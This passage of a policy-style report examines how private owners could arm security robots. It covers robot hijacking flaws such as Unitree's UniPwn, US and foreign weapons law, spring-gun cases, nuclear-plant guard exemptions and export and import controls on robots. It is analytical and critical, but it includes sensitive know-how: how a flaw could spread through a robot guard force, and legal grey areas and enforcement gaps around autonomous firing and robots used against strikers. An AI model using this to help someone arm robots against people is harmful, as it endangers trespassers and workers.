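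Musk was arguing for more voting power, and by "army" he may have meant only a very large number of Tesla's Optimus humanoids, which the company designs as workers. His remark shows that he expected whoever ran Tesla to have influence over its robots and thought this important enough to raise with investors, but not that Tesla could take command of a robot after selling it. A bunker owner who bought a hundred humanoids to be free of his guards would have reason to ask how much influence the maker kept over them.

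### Intruders

An outsider could also take control of the robots without the maker's permission. In March 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access tunnel to a cloud service in China, through which somebody outside the owner's network could reach the robot. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* notes that such robots later turned up on networks at MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. If universities with such strong computer science departments had this tunnel on their networks, a warehouse owner would be unlikely to notice it.

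The tunnel does not prove that Unitree or the Chinese government spied on anyone. A company might build such a connection to help customers with repairs and then forget to mention or secure it. The danger to the owner is much the same either way, since anyone who gained access to the tunnel could use it.

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published a second flaw, called UniPwn, that affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot's main computer, and an infected robot could infect others nearby on its own. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them in updates.

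The UniPwn flaw is good evidence that an attacker could take over a whole force of robots at once. To turn 50 human guards, he would have to bribe or threaten each one, and any of them might report him. With a flaw like this, he might need to get close to only one robot, and patrol robots regularly come to the fence. The infection could then spread when the robots returned to their chargers. There seems to be no record of criminals doing this to a guard force, and control of a robot's computer might not be enough to fire a weapon with separate controls.

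An owner could try to keep out both the maker and intruders by disconnecting his robots from the internet. That would have closed the Go1's tunnel but not stopped UniPwn, which works over a short-range radio link. It would also cut the robots off from the updates that fix such flaws, so the owner would have to either trust the maker to send him software or run old software whose weaknesses attackers might already know.

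A buyer could instead hire engineers to build robots with free software such as ROS, which nobody can revoke. The engineers would have to write much of the remaining software. They would also have to find the security flaws that a large maker's customers and outside researchers would otherwise find. The buyer would depend on those engineers instead of a robot company.

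## Weapons law, the use of force and the companies allowed exceptions

A buyer whose own engineers built his robots would still be subject to the law, even though robot makers' contracts would not bind him. Congress has banned armed drones and new civilian machine guns, but it does not seem to have passed a law specifically about guns on ground robots. State courts decided decades ago what an owner may do to trespassers with an unattended gun.

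### Machine guns and robot triggers

Federal law, as published by GovInfo, defines a machine gun as any weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", without manual reloading. The definition also covers parts intended only for converting an ordinary gun into a machine gun.

Possessing or transferring a machine gun is a federal crime unless somebody lawfully possessed the gun before 19 May 1986, according to an appeals court opinion on Leagle. The maximum sentence is ten years. In *USA v. Kittson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction under this ban and quoted its main exception, which covers transfers to or by the federal government or a state, and possession under their authority.

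A rich buyer could still get old machine guns. Private owners may sell registered ones with the approval of the federal firearms agency (ATF) in states that permit it, and the fixed supply has pushed prices into the tens of thousands of dollars. At $40,000 per gun, arming 50 robots with one each would cost $2 million. The buyer would also have to register every gun with the government, so he could not build such a force secretly.

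On an armed robot, it can be unclear what counts as the trigger. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Camp* (2003), a Louisiana man had put a motor and part of a fishing reel inside the trigger guard of a semi-automatic rifle. When he pulled a switch, the reel turned and worked the original trigger repeatedly. A lower court dismissed the charge because the original trigger moved separately for each shot. The appeals court reinstated it, reasoning that a trigger is whatever mechanism starts the firing sequence, in this case the switch.

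On a robot, a motor or an electrical signal always fires the gun in place of a finger on the trigger, so *Camp* is probably the closest precedent. A robot is very likely a machine gun if it fires a burst when its operator presses a button once, but probably isn't if it fires a single shot for each press.

The law is less clear if the robot fires by itself. Suppose the owner switches it on at dusk and the software fires five separate shots during the night. A prosecutor could argue that the switch was the trigger and that one human action led to all five shots. The owner could reply that each shot needed a new detection and a new signal.

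The robot's owner might find some support in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun. A bump stock uses recoil to help a person fire very quickly, and the court decided that each shot still needed its own function of the trigger. But a shooter using a bump stock has to keep pushing the gun forward, whereas the robot might fire without its owner doing anything. No court appears to have decided a case like his.

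An ordinary rifle or shotgun on a ground robot is therefore probably legal to own in most states if an operator triggers every shot, and so is the Thermonator's flamethrower. Other gun laws are hard to apply to robots. Massachusetts and Oregon require owners to lock up guns they are not carrying or controlling, and it is unclear whether owners control a loaded rifle on a robot they are steering around a yard from another city.

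### Drones and hunting by internet

The rule for drones is much clearer. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) warns that section 363 of a 2018 aviation law makes it illegal to operate a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the agency's administrator has specifically authorised it. A dangerous weapon is anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury. The fine is up to $25,000 for each violation.

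Pepper gel probably falls outside that definition because it seldom does lasting damage. A Taser is harder to classify, since people have died after Taser shocks. A drone that rams people at 60 miles an hour can cause serious injury, but the ban covers drones "equipped or armed with" a weapon, and that wording may not cover a drone that is itself the weapon. The FAA regulates outdoor airspace, so the ban may not apply to a drone that flies only inside a school.

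Some states add criminal penalties. Operating an armed drone is a felony in Wisconsin, and possessing one is a felony in North Carolina. These laws, like section 363, do not apply to a robot dog with the same gun.

States also reacted quickly to an early remote-controlled gun. In 2005, Texas businessman John Lockwood offered customers the chance to shoot animals on a ranch over the internet, using a rifle on a motorised mount. Most states have since banned internet hunting. The bans protect animals and have little bearing on guarding property, but the episode suggests that an internet-controlled rifle on private land was legal before lawmakers acted.

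### Licences for guards

Guard licensing mostly concerns people. States license firms that guard other people's property, as Texas does with companies like Mithril, and check their guards' records and training. An owner who buys robots to guard his own land may not need a firm's licence.

Staff who operate an armed security robot for its owner might need a state license. In Texas, an in-house guard who carries a gun needs a commission from the state. Someone who fires a robot's gun from a control room doesn't literally carry it, so regulators would have to decide whether the rule applies to them. If the robot fires by itself, there is no guard to license. A state could require the owner to register the robot and prove that it works, but none appears to do so.

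### Bills against armed robots

Massachusetts has come closest to a general ban. In May 2026, its House of Representatives voted 155–1 for a bill against armed robots, according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics and two industry groups testified for the Senate's version in July 2025.

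The Senate has been slower, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) shows the bill still in a Senate committee at the end of August, a month after the formal session was due to finish. There seems to be no record of a vote since. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the legislature's term ends in early January 2027. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2024) shows that an earlier version lapsed in December 2024.

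The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot with a weapon on it. A first offender would serve at least 18 months, and a fourth offence would carry 10 to 15 years. The bill counts pepper spray and kinetic projectiles as weapons, so it would ban most of the less-lethal robots that companies have offered to schools and homes.

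The bill's definition of a weapon includes any device "designed to threaten" death or injury, which might cover a fake rifle that an owner mounted only to scare people. The bill defines a robot as a device that can move, fly or navigate while its operator or supervisor is elsewhere. It is unclear whether this covers a turret bolted to a wall, which stays in place but moves to aim.

The bill would also forbid anyone to use a robot, even an unarmed one, to physically restrain a person. Using a humanoid to hold a burglar until the police came would therefore be illegal. An owner would still need a few human guards to make arrests, even if robots were capable of making them.

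Private security gets no exemption. The military, the National Guard and defence contractors get limited exemptions, and the attorney general could grant waivers for education, entertainment or research into preventing misuse. Police could use armed robots to dispose of bombs, and to destroy property when someone's life is in danger. The Athol Daily News describes the second exception as covering "imminent threats", but the text mentions only property, so police apparently could not use a robot to shoot an attacker.

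Michael Day, who introduced the bill on the House floor, cited a man in Tennessee who had prepared to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and a teenager in Arizona who had planned to bomb a pride parade. Another ban would probably not have deterred either of them, since both were already breaking serious laws. The ban would do more to stop a company that wanted to arm its guard robots openly and had legal advice.

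Police use of robots has been the main obstacle to a ban in California. In 2024, both chambers unanimously passed a bill that made violations only an infraction, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He supported the aim but objected that police sometimes use robots to drive armed suspects out of buildings with less-lethal force, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024). An exemption for police would have met that objection without helping private buyers. A second bill died in committee, and the Senate returned it in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB93* (2025).

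New York's Senate bill *S. 3133* lists flamethrowers as weapons. It went back to a committee in January 2026, and FastDemocracy's *S 3133* (2025) records no votes on it. Legislators in Montana and Rhode Island had proposed stricter bills that would also restrict police, but none had passed when Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* appeared. No state seems to have enacted a general ban on armed ground robots since.

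### Spring guns

Even where an owner can legally put a gun on a robot, he might not be allowed to shoot anyone with it. The most relevant cases concern spring guns, which are rigged to fire when an intruder opens a door or trips a wire.

Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that thieves had repeatedly broken into. In 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it at Bertha's suggestion so that it would hit an intruder's legs. They put up no warning sign. When Marvin Katko came in looking for old bottles and jars and opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and destroyed part of his leg bone.

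Katko pleaded guilty to a minor theft, then sued. A jury awarded him $30,000, roughly $240,000 in today's money, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). The court reasoned that human life and limb are worth more than property, so an owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure a mere trespasser or petty thief. He may use a device to inflict such force only if he would be entitled to use the same force in person.

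In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the California Supreme Court upheld a jury's conviction of Don Ceballos for assault with a deadly weapon. Ceballos had lost some tools from his garage and later found signs that someone had tried to break in again. He mounted a pistol inside, aimed it at the doors and connected it to them by wire. While he was out, two teenage boys broke the lock, and the gun shot one of them, who was unarmed, in the face.

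Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot the boys if he had been at home. The court disagreed because the building was empty and the burglary had threatened nobody's life. It also refused to apply Iowa's test in criminal cases. It reasoned that allowing people to set such guns at their own risk would endanger children, firefighters and police. It added that "deadly mechanical devices are without mercy or discretion", whereas a person who is present might realise that he doesn't need to shoot.

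These two approaches could lead to different results for a sentry robot that fired only at people who were shooting at someone. The owner could lawfully have shot such a person himself, so the robot might satisfy Iowa's test. It could still fail in California, where the court objected to deadly devices as such. The owner's best argument there would be that his software, unlike a wire, has discretion, and he would need strong evidence that it rarely made mistakes.

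### The man at the fence

The man who climbs a warehouse fence at night would have different rights depending on the weapon and on who decided to use it.

| What happens | An operator approves the force | The machine decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| An unarmed thief climbs in and a robot shoots him | A crime in most states, though Texas allows some shooting of thieves at night | Very probably a crime, including in Texas |
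| A trespasser ignores an order to leave and a robot sprays him with pepper gel | Often lawful if the force is reasonable | Unclear |
| An intruder aims a gun at a cleaner and a robot shoots him | Usually lawful as defence of another person | Possibly lawful under Iowa's test, much riskier in California |

An operator cannot easily claim self-defence, because he is in no danger. A thief who attacks the robot with bolt cutters is damaging property, and in most states nobody may kill him to protect property, however expensive it is. The operator also has a camera, a loudspeaker and perhaps plenty of time, so a jury could reasonably expect more patience from him than from a frightened guard.

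Texas is one of the US states most favourable to owners who use force to protect property, but even there a robot owner's defence might depend on whether a human decided to shoot. The state's penal code allows deadly force against someone stealing at night if the owner reasonably believes it is necessary and has no other safe way to protect or recover the property. A separate section withdraws this permission if the force comes from a device that is designed to kill or seriously injure, or that the owner knows has a substantial risk of doing so. A remote operator who decided to shoot could argue that he was simply using a gun, but an owner who left the decision to software would have a much weaker case.

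The most useful guide to the law on pepper gel is the Model Penal Code, a draft that many states have used in writing their own laws. It allows a protective device that doesn't create a substantial risk of death or serious injury, as long as using it is reasonable and either such devices are customary or the owner takes care to warn likely intruders. An electric fence with signs can meet these conditions. An autonomous pepper robot with signs might too, because pepper rarely causes serious injury, but spraying the people it met would have to be reasonable. On a busy site, a robot with 99.9% accuracy might wrongly spray six people a month, which could lead to 72 lawsuits a year.

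Approving shots also exposes the operator to prosecution, which gives him a selfish reason, besides any moral one, to refuse an unlawful order. If the robot fired autonomously, there would be no operator, and the owner would be the obvious defendant. Ceballos was prosecuted even though he was not at home when his trap gun fired.

### Joh and Terzian

In *Private Security Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and Deadly Force* (2017), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argued that private security companies could well raise the question of robots using force, though most concern about armed robots has focused on armies and police. She also argued that these companies face much weaker regulation than the police, and she wanted lawmakers to consider what force private robots may use before companies begin to arm them.

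The rules for police robots are also fairly weak. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari call current regulation "anemic" and consider extending the laws on officers' conduct to their machines. American police have very rarely used robots to apply force. In the best-known case, Dallas police killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot. San Francisco approved a policy allowing armed robots in 2022 but reversed it after a public backlash. A private company can adopt such a policy without a public vote, so it may not face a backlash that would stop it.

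Joh's concern is most persuasive for less-lethal weapons. The spring-gun cases already make it very risky to let a robot shoot trespassers, but they give little guidance on a robot that uses pepper spray or a Taser. These are the weapons companies are trying to sell.

In *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms* (2013), Dan Terzian argued that robotic weapons can be "arms" under the Second Amendment. Some scholars had concluded, partly from the Supreme Court's decision in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), that the amendment protects only weapons a person can carry in their hands. Terzian thought neither *Heller* nor the scholarship supported this limit. The amendment's wording partly supports his position, since it protects a right to keep arms as well as to bear them.

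Later decisions both help and hurt his case. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the Supreme Court rejected a ruling that stun guns lacked protection because they didn't exist when the amendment was written, so a robot's novelty is not enough to exclude it. But *Heller* protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes, and hardly anyone owns an armed robot. Since 2022, the court has also judged gun laws by whether they fit American historical tradition. In 1771, New Jersey banned setting guns to go off by a string or other contrivance, which is a fairly good historical precedent for banning guns that fire without a person.

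Even if Terzian is right, a right to own a robotic weapon would not include a right to shoot trespassers with it. The Brineys' shotgun was legal, but they were still held liable for rigging it as a trap that injured a trespasser. Terzian's argument is more relevant to bans on possession, like the one proposed in Massachusetts. If such a ban became law, an owner could use his argument to challenge it.

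### Britain and the European Union

British law is much stricter for private buyers. Section 5 of the Firearms Act 1968 prohibits automatic weapons, Tasers and weapons that discharge a noxious liquid or gas, unless the government gives special permission. Guards in Britain don't ordinarily carry any of these, and a robot with pepper gel would need the same permission as one with a machine gun.

The Offences against the Person Act 1861 also makes it a crime to set a spring gun, man trap or "other engine" meant to kill or seriously injure a trespasser. In *R v Cockburn* (2008), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had rigged a heavy spiked object to swing at anyone opening his shed. An autonomous gun would very likely count as an engine too. The Act exempts devices that protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise, but an owner who relied on this exemption would still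 be subject to firearms law and homicide law.

EU firearms law generally bars civilians from having automatic weapons, but a 2021 directive lets member states make individual exceptions to protect critical infrastructure, valuable convoys and sensitive premises. A power company might qualify, but a wealthy homeowner probably would not. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems and does not specifically address armed guard robots. Each country's criminal law determines when anyone may use force.

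### Machine guns at nuclear plants

A government that wants a private company to be well armed can exempt it from some weapons laws, as the United States has done for nuclear plants. In 2005, Congress added section 161A to the Atomic Energy Act. It lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorise guards at sites it licenses to have machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and large magazines, even where state or federal law would otherwise prevent this. The NRC's detailed rules, finished in 2023, exclude destructive devices such as grenade launchers.

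The company operating the plant has to apply, explain how it will use the weapons, and train its guards with them. The guards need a federal background check. They may be the company's own employees or a contractor's, and the plant's security managers, not the army or police, command them. The guards are a privately run force that can lawfully have new machine guns, which is very close to what a rich buyer might want.

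But the NRC's security rules require a nuclear power plant to have at least ten armed responders available at all times. Staffing one post around the clock takes about 4.2 employees, so a plant needs at least 42, not counting anyone who watches cameras or checks bags. Section 161A changes only what the guards may carry. They may use deadly force when they reasonably believe it necessary to defend themselves or others, or in other circumstances the law already allows.

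More than 50 American plants could apply. There appears to be no public count of those with machine guns, and plants keep their security plans confidential. Several in New York and California have used section 161A more modestly, to keep rifles and magazines that state law restricts.

Remote weapons are a natural next step because guards are a large expense for a plant. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have studied guns that a person fires remotely from a protected room. It is unclear whether any commercial plant has installed them. A plant that did would still need its ten responders unless the NRC agreed to change the requirement.

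### Ukrainian companies with air defences

Ukraine has allowed a wider range of companies to use military weapons, but only against attacks from the air. In November 2025, its government began a trial in which companies form groups to defend their sites and help protect the country. ArmyInform's *Critical infrastructure enterprises will be able to join the state air defense* (2025) reports that energy, communications, transport and water companies could join first, along with others that had enough resources and met security requirements. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Strengthening air defense* describes this as the first time the state has let companies take part in such protection.

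Companies supply the people for the air-defence groups, and the Air Force controls when they fire. According to UNN's *Critical infrastructure enterprises can join the air defense system*, the groups act only on military commands, and their leaders work inside the Air Force's digital control system. A company may buy air-defence equipment or receive it from the state, but only by decision of the military command or through a supply procedure agreed by the defence ministry.

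The government later tightened and expanded the scheme. Kravchenko reports in *The government allowed critical enterprises to create their own air defense groups* that members must train and be certified at institutions the ministry chooses, and that the government was updating the rules for storing and accounting for weapons and ammunition. In March 2026, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a decision to strengthen the groups, according to ArmyInform's *The government has strengthened the capabilities of private air-defense groups* (2026).

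At an early count, 13 companies were authorised, and one had a group already shooting down drones in the Kharkiv region (Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine expands air defence architecture with private sector units*). The prime minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, later put the number at 25, most of them still forming their groups. In Ukrinform's *Svyrydenko*, she said the groups had shot down more than ten drones. This is good evidence that the scheme works, but the number is tiny for this war, so it's too early to judge how much protection the scheme provides.

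According to The Public's *A private air defence system has been launched in Ukraine*, companies of any ownership may take part, but only under martial law and for no more than two years. A factory owner can therefore get powerful weapons legally, but he can't decide to fire them or count on keeping them after the war. If he turned them on strikers, his staff would be acting without military orders and breaking criminal law.

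### Who would stop a rich buyer?

In the US, the ATF would investigate illegal machine guns, the FAA would fine the operator of an armed drone, and local police and prosecutors would handle a shooting. A billionaire could easily pay the fines or a judgment the size of Katko's, though the Brineys had to sell 80 acres of their farm to help pay Katko. Prison would be a much stronger deterrent, so the Massachusetts bill's mandatory sentences would matter more to him than California's proposed infraction.

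Police generally need a warrant to search private land, so an owner could keep illegal robots hidden behind a wall for years unless an employee reported him or a robot hurt someone. The Massachusetts bill would let anyone harmed by a violation sue and recover legal fees if they won, so enforcement would not depend entirely on a prosecutor who might know the owner or want his donations. But an injured trespasser may be afraid to come forward, and a rich owner can offer him money to settle quietly.

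A friendly state government could also try to change the rules. In February 2026, two West Virginia senators introduced *Senate Bill 1071* (2026) for "the procurement and sale of machine guns to qualified members of the public". The state police would have sold new automatic weapons, including M249-type light machine guns, with a $250 surcharge, according to *State bill would sell machine guns to the public* (2026). The sponsors relied on the exception for transfers by a state, which would have let residents avoid the high prices of pre-1986 guns.

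This probably would not have worked. A sale by the state might fit the exception, but the buyer would then have to show that he possessed the gun under the state's authority, not merely with its approval. The committee's lawyer knew of no case allowing a state to transfer machine guns to private citizens. Coyne (2026), in *Smith shoots straight, takes full responsibility*, reports that the Senate's Republican president, Randy Smith, consulted gun-rights groups and then stopped the bill because he thought it would not survive a legal challenge. He invited its supporters to try again the next year.

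The federal government has more power to help a favoured owner. The FAA's administrator can authorise an armed drone, federal prosecutors can decline to bring a case, and the president can pardon federal crimes. None of them can stop a state from prosecuting a killing, so the owner would also need support from state officials.

A private buyer has more freedom in a weak state. The owner of a mine in a region with few police and slow courts could use something like the Skunk on strikers with little fear of punishment, especially if the government shared in the profits. The owner might need an export licence to get the machines there, but local law would matter only if someone was able and willing to enforce it.

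Before a collapse, Rushkoff's bunker owner could probably store ordinary semi-automatic rifles and unarmed robots together without breaking federal law. Even the Massachusetts bill would not apply until he mounted a rifle on a robot, and he could wait to do that until after the collapse, when nobody could prosecute him.

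## Export and import controls on robots and their weapons

Trade law also treats a robot and a rifle as separate goods until someone joins them. Governments let companies export most unarmed robots with few formalities, but they check who will receive a weapon and sometimes refuse permission. Import controls affect American buyers more than export controls do. In July 2026 the US barred new models of foreign-made robots from its market, mainly because officials feared spying and dependence on foreign suppliers.

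### How export controls sort goods

Most exporting countries keep two lists of sensitive goods. A munitions list covers weapons, military vehicles and many of their parts, while a dual-use list covers civilian goods that also have military uses, such as good thermal cameras. A company can usually export anything else without a licence, unless the customer or the destination is under sanctions.

In the US, the State Department runs the US Munitions List and the Commerce Department runs the dual-use list, called the Commerce Control List. Goods sometimes move from one list to the other. When the State Department revised its munitions category for ground vehicles, Commerce published a companion rule for items that no longer justified such strict control.

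About 40 countries coordinate their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but each decides which exports to license. EU countries share one dual-use list under a 2021 regulation. A general note in an earlier version of that list refers exporters of goods "designed or modified for military use" to each country's own military list.

An ordinary robot dog is on neither the munitions lists nor the dual-use lists. The dual-use entries for robots cover unusual machines, such as those that can withstand heavy radiation or work safely among explosives. A patrol robot's thermal camera might need a licence even if the robot doesn't. A robot specially designed for military use counts as a munition even without a gun, so classification depends much more on the maker's design than on the buyer's plans.

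A remote weapon station counts as a munition even without a gun installed. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) includes "gun-mountings", which it defines as fixtures for mounting a gun on a ground vehicle, aircraft, vessel or structure. This covers a turret on a wall as well as one on a robot. Ireland's military list, in the Irish Statute Book, has the same entry. The US Munitions List, in the eCFR, puts mounts specially designed for ground vehicles in the same category as the vehicles.

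Less-lethal weapons face intermediate controls. The US generally controls Tasers and larger pepper sprayers through the Commerce Department, partly because police abroad might misuse them. Separate EU rules on goods that could be used for torture require a licence to export some pepper sprayers, including remote-controlled ones that attach to a wall or ceiling.

| Item | Usual US classification | Department that licenses exports |
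|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot dog | Civil good with no specific entry | Usually no licence needed |
| Taser or large pepper sprayer | Dual-use | Commerce |
| Semi-automatic rifle | Dual-use since 2020 | Commerce |
| Machine gun | Munition | State |
| Gun mount specially designed for a ground vehicle | Munition | State |

### A mine orders a robot and a weapon station

Suppose a mining company in a country not under an arms embargo orders a robot dog from one American company and a remote weapon station from another.

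The robot's maker has to check that the mine isn't on a US government list of barred customers. It also can't ignore warning signs, such as a buyer who won't explain what the robot is for. If nothing looks wrong, it can probably ship the robot without a licence, and no official will review the sale.

The weapon station's maker must apply to the State Department for an export licence and name the user and the purpose. For more sensitive equipment, the mining company must also sign a certificate promising not to pass it on, and the State Department can require the government of the country where the mine is located to sign too. Under a programme called Blue Lantern, American embassy staff check a small share of these deals before or after delivery. A mining company that admitted it wanted to point machine guns at strikers would probably struggle to get a licence. If it lied, it could be prosecuted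 and lose future supplies.

The mine's technicians then attach the weapon station to the robot. They aren't exporting anything, so this step triggers no new check. The mine would still need American permission to sell the armed robot to someone else or move it to another country, because the State Department's conditions still apply to the weapon station.

Officials may not have considered the armed robot as a whole. The State Department might know only that the mine wanted a gun mount for a vehicle, and the robot's maker might not know about the gun at all. Both sellers could answer every question truthfully without learning what the mine was building.

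Both the US and the EU have rules to cover unlisted goods with a military purpose, but they would seldom help here. The EU regulation requires exporters to notify the authorities if they know that an unlisted item will become part of a military item in a country under an arms embargo. The mine's country isn't under an embargo. The comparable US rule applies only to certain countries, including China and Russia.

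These gaps matter less than they might seem because the government still controls the weapons. Export and import controls are much weaker when buyers can legally get guns in their own country. They then import only an unarmed robot, leaving that country's gun laws to control the weapon.

### China's controls on drones and parts

China, which makes most of the cheap robot dogs, does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement and sets its own export control lists. In September 2023 it began requiring licences to export some drones and certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment. A year later it dropped a temporary control on some consumer drones and barred sellers from exporting any unlisted civilian drone they know is for military use, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

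None of these rules seems to cover ordinary robot dogs or humanoids. China's export control law does require a licence for unlisted goods if the seller knows they might endanger China's national security or contribute to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, but a sale to a US warehouse owner who wants to frighten burglars is unlikely to meet any of those conditions. Throwflame's flamethrower robot appears to be built on the Chinese-made Unitree Go2, which is some evidence that China's controls don't keep armable robots from private buyers abroad.

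China's controls on parts can still affect robots made in other countries. Many robot motors use magnets that contain rare earths, and in April 2025 China began requiring licences to export several of these metals and magnets made from them. Elon Musk said that month that the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid and that China wanted assurances that the magnets weren't for military use. It apparently requires no such assurance from foreign buyers of complete Chinese humanoids.

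### The US ban on new foreign robots

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, market or sell them in the country. The FCC can't authorise equipment on its Covered List. It added foreign-made drones and their critical parts to the list in December 2025, and on 28 July 2026 it added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices".

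In its notice, the FCC (2026) relied on a finding by national security agencies that the White House had convened. The agencies warned that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to watch Americans, and that reliance on foreign robots could disrupt the economy. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the finding cites incidents including the flaws in Unitree's robots and a separate flaw that let outsiders see through the cameras of thousands of household robots.

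Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* gives the definition that the FCC adopted from the agencies. An advanced robotic device can move or navigate on the ground and operates at a distance from a human, either on commands or in response to its sensors. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds, including any docking station, and has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

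The definition covers robot dogs, humanoids and wheeled patrol robots. It also covers many robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, but probably not a gun turret on a wall, which can't move along the ground. It excludes drones, which have their own entry, as well as connected cars, certain medical devices and fixed industrial robots.

A robot counts as foreign unless it is built in an American factory and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of all its parts. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029, according to Fenwick and Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). K&L Gates gives 70%, which is probably a mistake, since Sidley cites the text of the procurement rule.

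Parts from allied countries count as foreign. The ban covers a Californian company that builds its robots in Canada or South Korea, but it might not cover a Chinese company with an American factory and enough American parts. Boston Dynamics' South Korean ownership therefore doesn't by itself bring its robots under the ban, but a new model with too many imported motors could be banned.

Under the restrictions, shops may keep importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised, and owners may keep using robots they have bought, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The change does not affect federal purchases, so the Covered List would not stop ICE from buying a new foreign robot that is off limits to a warehouse owner.

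### Conditional approval

A foreign maker can ask the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, to exempt a robot or a class of robots. Only the Pentagon can grant this "conditional approval". The maker must disclose its owners, suppliers and parts, and where it designed the robot and its software. It must also submit a plan to move production to the US, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. A company officer must certify the application.

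Sidley notes that successful applicants must report their progress every quarter. A company that loses its approval can never apply again. Applications close on 1 January 2028. After that, a maker could not seek individual approval to sell a new foreign model in the US unless the government extended the deadline.

These requirements suit a large manufacturer that already wanted an American factory. A small foreign company that sells a few dozen security robots a year would find them very hard to meet, even if its software were perfectly secure.

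### Changes since August

The FCC's rules forbid changes to equipment on the Covered List, so without an exception, makers could not have fixed security flaws in foreign robots that the FCC had authorised before the ban. The FCC (2026) therefore issued a waiver on the day of the ban. Until at least 1 January 2029, the waiver allows software updates that protect consumers. Changes to hardware still need separate permission.

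The FCC first gave that permission in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. The recipient seems to have been Intel, since TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the company got a waiver for its foreign-made factory robots. A chip company with expensive factories can probably make a better case for a waiver than the owner of ten guard robots.

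Another rule took effect on 13 October. It bars some products that contain processing chips or similar components from companies named on the Covered List, such as Huawei, wherever the maker assembles the product. The FCC soon blocked two products because they contained components from a Huawei subsidiary. Wiley points out that the rule doesn't cover every foreign component, so it is much narrower than the robot ban.

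The FCC has also proposed lowering the limit on foreign robots a company may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40. This would mostly affect laboratories and developers.

The ban on robots could become stricter. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the FCC has proposed to stop imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved. There seems to be no such proposal for ground robots, but the drone proposal shows that earlier approval doesn't guarantee continued sales.

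### The GUARD Act

Congress was already considering a narrower ban when the FCC acted. U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026), which John Moolenaar and two colleagues introduced in June, would require security agencies to review humanoids and robot dogs from China and other "foreign adversaries". Those that posed an unacceptable risk would go on the Covered List, as would any that the agencies failed to review within a year. The bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and does not appear to have left it.

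On 22 July, the House voted 216 to 212 to pass an annual defence bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The bill includes a provision under the same name. Accounts of the provision differ, but the law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes it as a ban on Pentagon purchases of humanoid robots from foreign adversaries, and Chen, in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, agrees that it leaves commercial sales untouched.

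*Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026), from Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China, describes a wider effect, saying the bill would make the Pentagon begin deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide. Cleary Gottlieb's full name for the humanoid provision differs from that of Moolenaar's bill, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the defence bill. Neither would immediately stop a private buyer from getting a Chinese robot.

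Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version of the defence bill because they opposed the war in Iran, and House Republicans planned to attach a disputed voting bill to the House version. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House version with a Senate committee's. Congress does not appear to have passed a final version since.

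The FCC's ban already covers nearly all the new robots that the GUARD Act was meant to keep out, as well as new robots from friendly countries. A law would still be harder to undo, because the Pentagon can exempt a whole class of robots from the ban by sending the FCC a new finding. A later administration could therefore reopen the market without a vote in Congress.

American robot companies stand to benefit from such bans. In *Endorsements for the GUARD Act*, published by the House Select Committee on China, Agility Robotics chief executive Peggy Johnson said the bill would send "an important market signal". Robbins (2026), who heads a trade group for drone and robot makers, told a House committee that one Chinese company accounted for 96% of the drones detected in US airspace by the time restrictions arrived. He argued that restrictions become more expensive as more people own the products.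 This is a good argument for acting early if the security risk is real, though his members would also gain customers.

### Price and supply for private buyers

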